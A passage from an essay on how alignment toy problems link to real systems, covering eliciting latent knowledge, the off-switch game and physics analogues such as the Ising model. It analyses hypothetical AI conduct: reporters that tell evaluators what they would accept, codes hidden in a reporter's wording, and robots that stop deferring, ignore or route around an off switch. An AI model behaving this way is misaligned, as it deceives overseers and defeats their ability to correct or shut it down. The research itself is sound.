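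The danger is also the same, since a series of actions too complicated for people to follow might end with the diamond gone and the camera rigged to show it still in place. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what a rigged camera would show. Extracting this information is the problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The natural approach is to attach a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

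Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two different reporters do equally well on those. The *direct translator* answers from the information inside the predictor. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location in that record and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. If a rigged camera shows the diamond in the vault after it has gone, the direct translator reports that it is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is still there.

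Suppose people label 1,000 training clips correctly. Both reporters score 1,000, and nobody knows which of them training would find. If people mislabel five clips, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 995, so training favours the wrong reporter.

### The five entries for ELK

The largest omission is the messiness of real networks. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows showing which depends on which, and that people reason with a different Bayes net. They mostly ignore labelling mistakes. They also restrict the questions to plain facts about the world, such as where the diamond is, and exclude questions about whether the AI is lying or what it wants.

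They give several reasons why the Bayes net should be harmless. A real predictor will probably do something similar at least some of the time. They tried several other simple predictors and found similar counterexamples for all of them. They also think it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks and fail on a tidy one. These reasons don't prove that the details are irrelevant, and the same people thought of the other simple cases. The assumption is closer to a Galilean idealisation, since they planned to move on to messier systems, and eventually to experiments, once they could handle the simple ones. They justify the restriction to plain facts separately, arguing that honest answers to even very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI.

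The entry on roles needs two answers, one for the link from the Bayes-net case to ELK and one for the link from ELK to alignment. Christiano and colleagues treat the Bayes-net case as a necessary subproblem of ELK, one that any solution will probably have to handle along with other difficulties. This follows if a solution has to work in the worst case. If it only had to work in practice, a developer could rely on some regularity in real training and succeed on every network anyone builds, yet still fail on the Bayes net. The link from ELK to alignment is closer to a reduction, because if narrow answers are enough to define an acceptable goal, a solution to ELK would supply a large part of a solution to alignment.

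A test on a real model could distinguish the two reporters that Christiano and colleagues describe, although they do not propose one. Experimenters could stage 100 pairs of scenes that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one scene of each pair and stolen in the other. A direct translator would get all 200 answers right. A human simulator would say "safe" every time and get 100 right. A reporter that guessed at random would also get about 100 right, but it would give different answers within about half the pairs, so the test has to count correct answers and not just differing ones. If a method works in the worst case, its reporter should score near 200 for any predictor that represents the thefts internally, so one clear failure would refute a worst-case claim. Success would be weaker evidence because the test covers only thefts that the experimenters could stage.

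Christiano and colleagues define success as a training method for which they can think of no counterexample despite trying hard, but they name no result that would make them give up the problem or change it. A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a result might look like. They imagine an AI that reads weather reports and must say whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. They define honesty mathematically, as accurate reporting of the AI's own beliefs, and prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. An AI that gives the answers its evaluators would accept behaves just like an honest one as long as the evaluators are right.

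If the 2021 report had said "if feedback on answers provably cannot separate the two reporters, we will stop trying to fix the problem with better answers", this theorem would have met the condition. Work on ELK could still have continued, because the theorem does not rule out methods that examine how a reporter arrives at its answers or methods that make honesty likely without guaranteeing it.

### The 2022 prize

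In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning method had to handle every counterexample listed so far, so that a critic would have to assume something new to break it. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Winning a prize did not mean that a method worked, and the center published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

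One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more, because the human simulator gives the same answer to any two scenes that look alike. A reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any world that fits the footage, then describing it. Other proposals rewarded a reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then hide information for the second AI in its choice of words. If the rules allowed only short, consistent answers, it could hide the information in claims that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

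Another proposal was to penalise sudden jumps in a reporter's answers when the world has barely changed. In one example, a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, first in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. Hardly anything has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator answers almost as before, while the human simulator jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the only one available is the change in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, this measure would badly understate some changes, because inserting the word "not" barely alters the predictor's state but greatly alters the world it describes.

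Many of the center's counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster for a network than translating its own knowledge. The center states this as an "if". The assumption is about the target and belongs in the entry on omissions, with a reason. If translation is usually easier for real networks, some of the rejected proposals might work in practice, even though they fail in the worst case.

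The counterexamples also needed stronger assumptions as the proposals improved. To defeat the codes that survived simple fixes, the center had to make what it called a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption". For a proposal that compressed the predictor's state, it conceded that its counterexample might not be computationally feasible. Shah's question of when a failure story is good enough applies here too, because the method has no rule for when an assumption is too pessimistic to count.

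Most of the submissions explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center had already considered. This may be because the obvious ideas were running out, or because the entrants had all learned the problem from the same report. The center went on to study a mathematical question about when to presume that quantities are independent, which it described as central to its approach to ELK.

### Vague entries with dates on them

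Researchers just starting on a problem may object that they cannot be this precise. Often they don't know what a solution would look like, and most of the work is finding the right concepts. If funders demanded a prediction on the first day, researchers might choose problems that are easy to state, which would worsen the selection effect that Wentworth complains about.

This is a good reason to accept vague entries, but not to omit them. The 2021 report never specified from whom the "latent" knowledge was hidden, and people worked on the problem for years without settling this. Friedl and colleagues pointed out the gap and defined latent knowledge as what is hidden from the person asking the question, whether or not the AI can observe it directly. An entry from 2021 could have read "facts that the questioner cannot see, exact definition to follow". Researchers can improve such an entry later,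 provided they date each version and keep the old ones where others can read them.

Stating in advance what a solution would show matters more in AI alignment than in physics. A physicist with a vague argument linking a toy problem to the real one can test it with an experiment, such as dropping a ball, but nobody can experiment on an AI system that does not exist yet. Critics can only challenge the steps that somebody has written down. Suppose a team tries to get honest answers about hidden tampering, fails, and then quietly restricts the problem to tampering that leaves some trace on camera. A later success would look like a solution to the original problem unless readers could still check the original wording.

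An entry can be vague as long as some result could contradict it. "A solution will improve our understanding of honesty" is useless because no result would count against it. "A reporter trained this way will beat chance on staged thefts in at least one real model within two years" leaves a lot open, but it could turn out to be false. The stopping condition needs the most care, because a team that is free to revise it can put off stopping forever. If the condition is met and the team wants to continue, it should at least write down why.

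Christiano and colleagues gave one date in their report. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding its difficulty. They did not say how much progress would be enough or what they would do if they fell short, so it is hard to judge whether the contest and its counterexamples met the goal. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues is a much clearer case of learning why the problem is hard, but it came about three and a half years after that date.

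## Putting omitted features back one at a time

A list of what a toy problem leaves out is also a list of things to test. A researcher can restore one omitted feature, leave everything else unchanged, and solve the problem again. If the conclusion still holds, the omission was harmless for that question, at least over the range of values tried. If the conclusion weakens, it holds under narrower conditions, which the linking argument should include. If it reverses, the toy problem is a guide only to targets that lack the feature. The next step is to restore features in pairs, because two omissions that are harmless separately can matter together.

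The off-switch game suits this test well. Anyone can solve it by hand, and researchers have been putting features back into it for years.

### Why an uncertain robot lets a human decide

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason for a machine to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but, unlike her, doesn't know how good the action would be for her.

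Suppose the robot thinks that acting is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a rational human, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −8. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot defers.

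The same reasoning works for other numbers. If G is the possible gain times its probability (here 6) and L is the possible loss times its probability (here 3.2), then acting is worth G − L and deferring to a rational human is worth G. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and switching off by G, and both margins are positive as long as the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. Even if the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the +10 outcome, it still prefers to defer, though only slightly, because deferring is worth 9.90 and acting is worth 9.82.

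The robot benefits from waiting because the human's response depends on what the action is worth to her. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave it working.

### Restoring single features

Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 3.2*e* = 6 − 9.2*e*. This stays above 2.8 until *e* reaches 3.2/9.2, or about 35%, so the conclusion is weaker but still holds when the human errs fairly often. But for the robot that puts 0.99 on +10, the limit is only 0.08/9.98, or about 0.8%.

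Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put human error back into the game themselves. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warned that a robot with too much confidence would be hard to correct, and that one with too little would be of little use. Their formula assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, but human error weakens the robot's incentive to accept shutdown even without that assumption. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

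Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, restored features one by one in this way. This game is a CIRL game, in which a machine learns what a person wants while helping them. One of the restored features was the burden that questions place on the human. If each question reduces the human's payoff by *c*, deferring is worth 6 − *c*, and the robot stops asking when *c* exceeds 3.2. A household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

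Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to sit out a round and then propose the second action than to switch off. This is only mild disobedience, since the robot does not carry out the action the human rejected, so they suggest treating obedience as a matter of degree.

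The conclusion reverses if the robot no longer shares the human's goal. If it gets a fixed reward of 10 for acting, whatever the human thinks, then acting is worth 10 to the robot and deferring only 6, because she will block it 40% of the time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the game starts with an agent already trying to optimise a human's utility, which is itself a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice normally have settled goals, which would make the game's original robot an exception, though it acknowledges rival views.

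### Restoring pairs

Overconfidence and human error show why single tests are not enough.

| Robot's probability of +10 | Human error | Acting | Deferring | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 2.80 | 6.00 | defer |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.82 | 9.90 | defer |
| 0.60 | 5% | 2.80 | 5.54 | defer |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.82 | 9.40 | act |

The robot still defers after either change alone, but not after both together. If the confident robot asked and heard "no", it would calculate an 84% chance that the human had made a mistake, compared with 7% for the less confident robot.

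Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives a similar example, in which an assistant is fairly sure that its user would like an expensive hotel. If the user makes the wrong choice about 1.2% of the time, that is enough for the assistant to book without asking. However rare the user's errors are, a sufficiently confident assistant will not ask. Neth agrees that it is reasonable for a robot to overrule a person who is probably mistaken if the robot's starting beliefs are sound. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human values correctly, and writing down the right starting beliefs about those values is presumably just as hard.

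Other pairs fail because both features reduce the same margin. In the original example, deferring beats acting by 3.2. A 20% error rate reduces that margin by 1.84 and a penalty for asking reduces it by 2, so deferring remains better with either feature alone but not with both. Ten omissions make 45 pairs, and those that reduce the same margin are a good place to start testing.

Asking repeatedly also becomes a problem when the human makes mistakes. If she never errs, one approval settles whether an action is good, and asking again does no harm. If she errs 5% of the time, one approval raises the robot's confidence from 60% to about 97%, and at that confidence it will defer again only if her error rate is below 2.7%. A robot that weighs each round separately will therefore stop asking, while one that plans ahead will ask a few more times and then stop. This resembles an objection that MIRI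 calls the problem of fully updated deference, in which a robot that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute with Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, and his centre at Berkeley. Losing the incentive to defer is dangerous mainly when the robot has confidently learned the wrong values.

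Adding a second robot is another change that can be harmless on its own. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), each robot's belief about the value of its own action is a bell curve. With a spread of 1 and a fixed level of human error, a robot defers to the human if the curve's average lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A robot with an average of 0.4 therefore defers when it is alone, and it still defers when a second robot acts without asking, provided that the values of the two actions simply add up. But if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, the first robot's average contribution rises to 0.55, and it stops deferring. If the human never erred, the robot would have no reason to stop deferring.

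### A robot with a faulty model

So far the robot has been uncertain or overconfident, but its model of the problem has been basically right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In one of his games, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth +2 or −50 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward model contains a sign error, so that it values the bad outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says. The error and the bad outcome occur together in 5% of games, and losing 50 in those games lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Her gains in the other games cannot make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

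An off switch that the robot is free to ignore makes no difference, because the faulty robot expects no gain from obeying. Forcing it to obey helps. The human orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which yields 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch does not work, it takes that route and the loss returns. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward was large, even a sound robot shut itself down. If the reward exactly offset what the robot would lose by shutting down, the robot's behavior depended on whether avoiding the switch brought a small penalty or a small benefit.

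A wrong prior (the robot's beliefs before it has observed anything) can do the same damage. A robot that starts out certain that an action is harmless will treat every "no" as a mistake, so no number of refusals will change that belief. Evidence can correct a prior that is only off by a factor of two.

The reply is that the game isolates one incentive and was never meant as a full design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, said they had made it as simple as possible, and listed faulty models among the things still to study. Hadfield-Menell called the related assumption that people know their own values from the start "wrong but perhaps useful" on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research. He also thinks many real failures come from missing features. For example, a website may measure how much people use it but not how much they regret using it.

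This is a good defence of the game as a source of concepts. The game shows that uncertainty about what somebody wants can make it worth waiting for their decision, and Carey accepts that the theorem holds when the robot's model has no errors. It is a weaker defence of applying the game's results to real systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that they expected their qualitative results to generalise, and Neth notes that Russell later treated the theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else in the design has gone wrong, so a faulty model is the central case and leaving it out is hard to justify. Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

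### What each side cannot see

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Part of the worry about advanced AI is that this won't be true. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the robot know things the human doesn't, while keeping the human rational and the goal shared.

In their main example, a robot helps somebody delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the robot has obtained either legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the human knows the version, and only the robot knows the type of code. If the code runs, the payoffs are:

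| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide by version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she allows it, and the overall average is 1. The pair can do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The human again allows the modern code only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore has the robot act without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

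Giving the human more information does not always make the robot more likely to wait for her decision. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best robot always waits if the human can see only the first digit, but if she can see the full number, the robot runs one type of code without asking. Researchers who partly restore an omitted feature therefore cannot assume that the result will fall between those of leaving it out and restoring it fully.

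The robot bypasses the human only when this raises her payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this could still be objectionable, because the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside their examples.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by giving the robot five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Nayebi proves that such a robot defers in a version of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantees to games with many steps. The robot now defers because deference is its first goal, and no longer in order to learn. The proof only covers a robot that has these goals in this order, and somebody still has to build one, so Carey's question remains.

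### When the missing part would make things simpler

Restoring an omitted feature sometimes makes a problem easier. If a toy problem lacks an essential part, its solution may need elaborate substitutes for that part, and researchers can spend a long time studying the substitutes. This danger may be particularly great with minds. If several parts of a mind can each veto an action, a model with only one of those parts could misdescribe the whole mind, however carefully people analyse the model.

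The file-deletion example shows how this happens. The robot cannot tell the human what type of code it has, so it uses waiting as a signal. It waits only with modern code, so when it waits, she can infer the type. If the robot can say "legacy" or "modern" before it waits, she knows everything relevant. She allows the two good combinations and blocks the two bad ones, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. The robot always defers, and the pair does better than before.

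Freedman and Gleave found something similar in their repeated game. The robot ignored the off switch because the human could say only "go ahead" or "switch off", and had no way to reject one action and ask for another. When they added "wait" as a third reply, the robot could propose its other action without disobeying, and it no longer had a reason to resist a real shutdown order.

When a solution relies on a strange trick, that is a reason to look for a missing feature and check whether the trick disappears once the feature is restored. But restoring too little of it can make matters worse. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which the robot can send some messages but not enough to report everything it sees. In these games, allowing one more message can change the best robot strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

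## How physicists learn which omitted details matter

Restoring omitted features one at a time works for a small game, but a bar of iron has far too many features for that. Physicists took about fifty years to find a way to calculate which details matter for one family of problems. The best-known model in that family at first led to a wrong conclusion about the system it was meant to represent.

### Ising's chain

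Iron loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough. In 1920 the physicist Wilhelm Lenz suggested a simple model of how magnets work, and he later gave it to his student Ernst Ising as a thesis topic. In the model, each atom is a tiny magnet, or spin, that points either up or down. Two neighbours have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they point opposite ways, a difference of 2J. Spins further apart do not interact. Heat disturbs the alignment. At temperature T, an arrangement of spins with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. The question is whether most spins keep pointing the same way without an outside magnetic field.

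Ising solved the model for spins in a single row. De Oliveira (2025), in *Origins of the Ising model*, goes through the calculation, which gives

m = sinh h / √(sinh² h + e^(−4J/kT)).

Here m is the magnetisation, from 0 (spins cancel out) to 1 (all aligned), and h is the strength of the outside field relative to kT. With no field, m is zero at every temperature above absolute zero, so the chain is never a magnet. But it can look very much like one in a weak field. At kT = J/5, h = 0.0001 gives m = 0.91.

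The reason is a contest between energy and entropy. Take a chain of N spins that all point up, and flip every spin to the right of some point. This creates one disagreement, which costs 2J, and there are N − 1 places to put it. Entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of possibilities, and a system settles where its energy minus T times its entropy is lowest. The break changes that quantity by

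2J − kT ln(N − 1).

This becomes negative once the chain is long enough, however low the temperature. At kT = J/5, that takes about e^10, or 22,000, spins. A much longer chain breaks up into stretches of roughly that length, some pointing up and some down, so their magnetizations cancel.

Ising then wrote in his thesis, wrongly, that he expected the same result in three dimensions. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017), a history whose first author is Ernst's son Thomas, explains his reasoning. He could not count the arrangements of a solid block, so he considered a bundle of identical chains and assumed that they would all have the same configuration, because differences between them would raise the energy. This makes the bundle a single chain of stronger spins, and he again found no magnetisation.

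But a bundle of fixed width is still one-dimensional. A break across ten chains takes 20J of energy, so at the same temperature a break becomes likely only when the bundle is about e^100, or 10^43, spins long. In a cube, the width grows with the length, so a break straight across never becomes likely. Ising's approximation left out this growth in width, which is what makes a block different from a chain.

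Some physicists doubted the extension early on. Karl Herzfeld remarked in 1925 that the three-dimensional result still needed a proof, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli thought that a three-dimensional version would very likely be magnetic. According to de Oliveira, a mathematician argued in a lecture that neither the two-dimensional nor the three-dimensional version would be magnetic, which irritated Rudolf Peierls into settling the matter in 1936.

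### Why a second dimension changes the answer

Peierls considered a flat square grid. Suppose the spins along its outer edge all point up. Any spin that points down must then lie inside a closed boundary that separates it from the edge. A boundary of length L passes between L disagreeing pairs, so it costs 2JL. To count the possible shapes, trace the boundary one step at a time. Each step can go in at most three directions, since it cannot double back, so there are at most about 3^L shapes. Energy minus T times entropy therefore changes by at least

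2JL − kT L ln 3 = L(2J − kT ln 3).

In the chain, the energy required stayed at 2J while the entropy grew with the chain's length, so the chain was disordered at any temperature above zero. On the grid, both energy and entropy grow in proportion to L, the length of the island's boundary, and the temperature determines which matters more. Below kT = 2J/ln 3, or about 1.82J, large islands of reversed spins take too much energy to form.

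A stricter version of the argument puts a limit on the number of reversed spins. Flipping everything inside a boundary removes the boundary and lowers the energy by 2JL, so the probability of any particular boundary is at most e^(−2JL/kT). A boundary around a given spin must cross the row to the right of that spin within L/2 places, which leaves at most (L/2) × 3^(L−1) candidates. At kT = J, the candidates of length 4, 6, 8 and so on contribute 0.018 + 0.004 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.024 altogether. However large the grid is, then, at most 2.4% of its spins point down on average, and the magnetisation is at least 95%. (The exact figure is 99.9%.)

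Peierls's proof had a flaw, which Robert Griffiths repaired in 1964, but its conclusion was right. The conclusion also holds in three dimensions, where the boundaries are closed surfaces.

### Right about one number, wrong about another

Pierre Weiss's 1907 mean-field theory of magnets erred in the other direction. In it, each spin responds to the average of all the others instead of to its own neighbours. Applied to Ising's spins, the theory predicts a magnet in every dimension, even in a one-dimensional chain. The predicted critical temperature, at which the magnetism disappears, is J/k times the number of neighbours.

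As the temperature T rises to the critical temperature T_c, the magnetisation falls to zero in proportion to (T_c − T)^β close to T_c. Mean-field theory also predicts that β = 1/2, whatever the number of dimensions.

| | Mean-field kT_c | Correct kT_c | Mean-field β | Correct β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2J | 0 | 1/2 | no transition |
| Square grid | 4J | 2.27J | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Cubic grid | 6J | 4.51J | 1/2 | about 0.326 |

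Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the critical temperature of the square grid in 1941, Lars Onsager solved the model on that grid without a magnetic field in 1944, and Chen-Ning Yang published the derivation of the exponent 1/8 in 1952. The values for the cubic grid come from numerical work. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) reports that nobody had solved the three-dimensional case exactly. Spektrum's *»Fields-Medaillen-würdig«* reports that AI has since settled the leading conjecture of percolation theory, a neighbouring subject, but no comparable result for the three-dimensional Ising model seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

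The differences between the exponents are easy to see in an experiment. When a magnet gets ten times closer to its critical temperature, its magnetisation falls by a factor of 10^β, which is 3.2 in mean-field theory, 2.1 on the cubic grid and 1.3 on the square grid.

The cubic grid's exponent also describes fluids. Below its critical temperature, a fluid can split into a dense liquid and a thin vapour, and the difference in density shrinks to zero at the critical point, much as magnetisation does. Pierre Curie noticed the analogy in 1895. The Ising model becomes a crude model of a fluid if "up" means a place with a molecule and "down" means an empty place. Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature of about 304 kelvin and water one of about 647 kelvin, but in both the density difference vanishes with an exponent close to 0.326, as does the magnetisation of magnets whose atoms favour a single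 axis.

The Ising model contains no hydrogen bonds or molecular shapes, yet it gives water's critical exponent very accurately. Physicists call this insensitivity to microscopic detail universality. The model cannot predict water's critical temperature of 647 kelvin, because physicists have to choose J, the strength of the interaction between neighboring spins, to match it. A linking argument for the Ising model therefore has to state which quantity it covers. During the 1940s and 1950s, many physicists dismissed the model as too unrealistic to describe magnetic materials, which was fair for critical temperatures but turned out to be wrong for exponents.

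### Calculating which details drop out

The explanation came from the renormalisation group, a procedure for working out how a system's description changes as one views it at larger and larger scales. Kenneth Wilson developed it in the early 1970s from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's.

The chain shows how it works. Write K for J/kT, the strength of the coupling relative to heat. Take three neighbouring spins and average over the middle one. If the outer two agree, the two settings of the middle spin have total weight e^(2K) + e^(−2K) = 2 cosh 2K, and if the outer two disagree, the total is 2. The outer spins thus behave as if they were direct neighbours with a new coupling

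K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

Removing every second spin in this way gives another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If K starts at 1, it becomes 0.66, and repeating the step gives 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. Any finite starting value shrinks towards zero in the same way, so at large enough scales every chain above absolute zero behaves like a row of unconnected spins, which reproduces Ising's result.

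On a square or cubic grid, averaging over some of the spins also creates new couplings between more distant ones, so physicists have to track many couplings and usually approximate. On these grids, a weak coupling still shrinks as the scale increases, but a strong one grows. At the critical temperature, these two tendencies balance and the system looks the same at every scale. The exponents depend on how small departures from that balance change as the scale doubles.

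In three dimensions, a departure from the critical temperature triples at each doubling of scale, so an error of 0.1% reaches about 73% after six doublings. Adding a weak coupling between second neighbours shifts the critical temperature. Once the physicist has allowed for this shift, the remaining effect shrinks to about 0.56 of its size at each doubling, and only 0.3% of it is left after ten. Second neighbours therefore affect the critical temperature but not the exponent. The calculation shows why each omission is justified and for which quantity, which is what philosophers want from a minimal model.

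The number of dimensions and the directions in which a spin can point still matter after the procedure. If spins can point in any direction, as they roughly can in iron, the three-dimensional exponent rises to about 0.37, and a two-dimensional grid with short-range couplings has no magnetisation above absolute zero. The range of the coupling also matters. Ising and colleagues note that even a chain becomes magnetic at low temperatures if the coupling between spins at distance r falls off slowly enough, as 1/r^(1+α) with α below 1.

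This list is hard to guess from which features look important. In 1991 de Oliveira studied a square-grid model in which each site tends to copy the majority of its neighbours, and found the same exponents as in the Ising model. The model never reaches thermal equilibrium, which seems fundamental because it defines the Ising model's probabilities.

### A proof that did not settle the link

In a spin glass, some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, with the two kinds of pair distributed at random. Suppose A and B have lower energy when they point the same way, as do B and C, but A and C have lower energy when they point opposite ways. No arrangement of the three spins then gives every pair its lowest energy. A large system has a huge number of such conflicts.

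In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a toy version of a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other. This removes geometry, as mean-field theory does for ordinary magnets. Their solution failed at low temperatures, where it gave an entropy of about −0.16k per spin. Entropy can't be negative here, because it is k times the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements, and there is always at least one. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi found a better solution, in which the spins can settle into very many different states, related like the branches of a family tree.

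Parisi's method involved steps that mathematicians couldn't justify, but his formula was right. Francesco Guerra proved half of it in 2003, and Michel Talagrand published a proof of the other half in 2006. Parisi shared a Nobel Prize in 2021, partly for this work. Spin glasses have also influenced neural-network theory and optimisation algorithms (ScholarPeer, *What Is Spin Glass?*, 2026).

Real spin glasses are three-dimensional, and their distant spins interact only weakly. Daniel Fisher and David Huse argued in the 1980s that Parisi's picture doesn't describe these materials. Like Peierls, they started from the energy needed to reverse a large cluster of spins. The cluster's boundary can run where the flip raises the energy of few pairs, so the energy needed grows slowly, roughly as L^0.2 for a cluster of width L. But if it grows at all, very large clusters take too much energy to flip,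 and only two states remain, each the mirror image of the other. In Parisi's picture, some rearrangements of the whole system take little energy however large the system is.

In principle, a simulation can decide between Parisi's picture and Fisher and Huse's by comparing two copies of a system with the same couplings, spin by spin. In Parisi's picture, the chance that the copies match on only about half their spins stays above zero as the system grows. In Fisher and Huse's, that chance falls as L^(−0.2), where L is the width of the cube in spins, so it drops by only about a quarter between cubes 8 spins wide and cubes 32 spins wide. A decline that slow is hard to distinguish from none, and low-temperature simulations become extremely slow for cubes much larger than that. Charles Newman and Daniel Stein ruled out the most direct translation of Parisi's picture to three dimensions, though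 subtler versions survive. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have reported settling the dispute.

Talagrand proved that the solution of the toy problem is correct, but his proof has no bearing on whether that solution describes a three-dimensional spin glass.

### A wormhole with five terms

A 2022 experiment is the clearest example of the danger of simplifying too far. Physicists have found that certain quantum systems without gravity are mathematically equivalent to systems with gravity. One candidate is the Sachdev-Ye-Kitaev (SYK) model, in which every group of four particles interacts with a random strength. With very many particles, two linked copies of the model correspond to two black holes joined by a wormhole. Briefly coupling the copies opens the wormhole, and a qubit (a unit of quantum information) that enters one copy comes out of the other.

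Simulating this takes one term for each group of four particles, so ten particles need 210 terms and a hundred need 3,921,225. According to Quanta Magazine's *Wormhole Experiment Called Into Question*, researchers generally agree that a hundred particles on each side would be enough for a convincing demonstration.

Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2022), in *Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor*, looked for a much smaller model. They treated the strengths of the 210 terms like the weights of a neural network and trained them to reproduce the ten-particle model's teleportation signal while pushing as many as possible to zero. Five terms and seven particles remained, few enough to run on nine qubits of a Google quantum processor. The processor teleported the qubit. The small model also had several features that theorists associate with wormholes, above all "perfect size winding".

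After a particle enters, its information spreads over combinations of one particle, three particles, five particles and so on. Each combination has a coefficient with a phase, which is an angle. Size winding is perfect if the phase of the squared coefficient depends only on the number of particles in the combination, called its size, and advances by equal steps as the size goes up. In the five-term model, the information reaches only three sizes. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the test for equal steps only checked whether the third point fell on the line through the other two.

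Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023), in *Comment on "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor"*, pointed out that all five terms commute, so the order in which they act makes no difference. Two such terms commute when they share an even number of particles, and here every pair shares exactly two. The full SYK model is chaotic, and black holes are thought to scramble information faster than anything else, but a system whose terms all commute cannot scramble chaotically.

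Kobrin and colleagues found three consequences:

- The small model does not settle down as a hot system should. The signals of single particles die away and then return, and only their average seems to decay.
- The teleportation signal has the expected single peak for the two particles used in training. For other pairs it oscillates, whereas in the ten-particle SYK model every pair gives a single peak.
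- Small commuting models with random strengths often have perfect size winding too, and it faded in the larger commuting models that Kobrin and colleagues tried.

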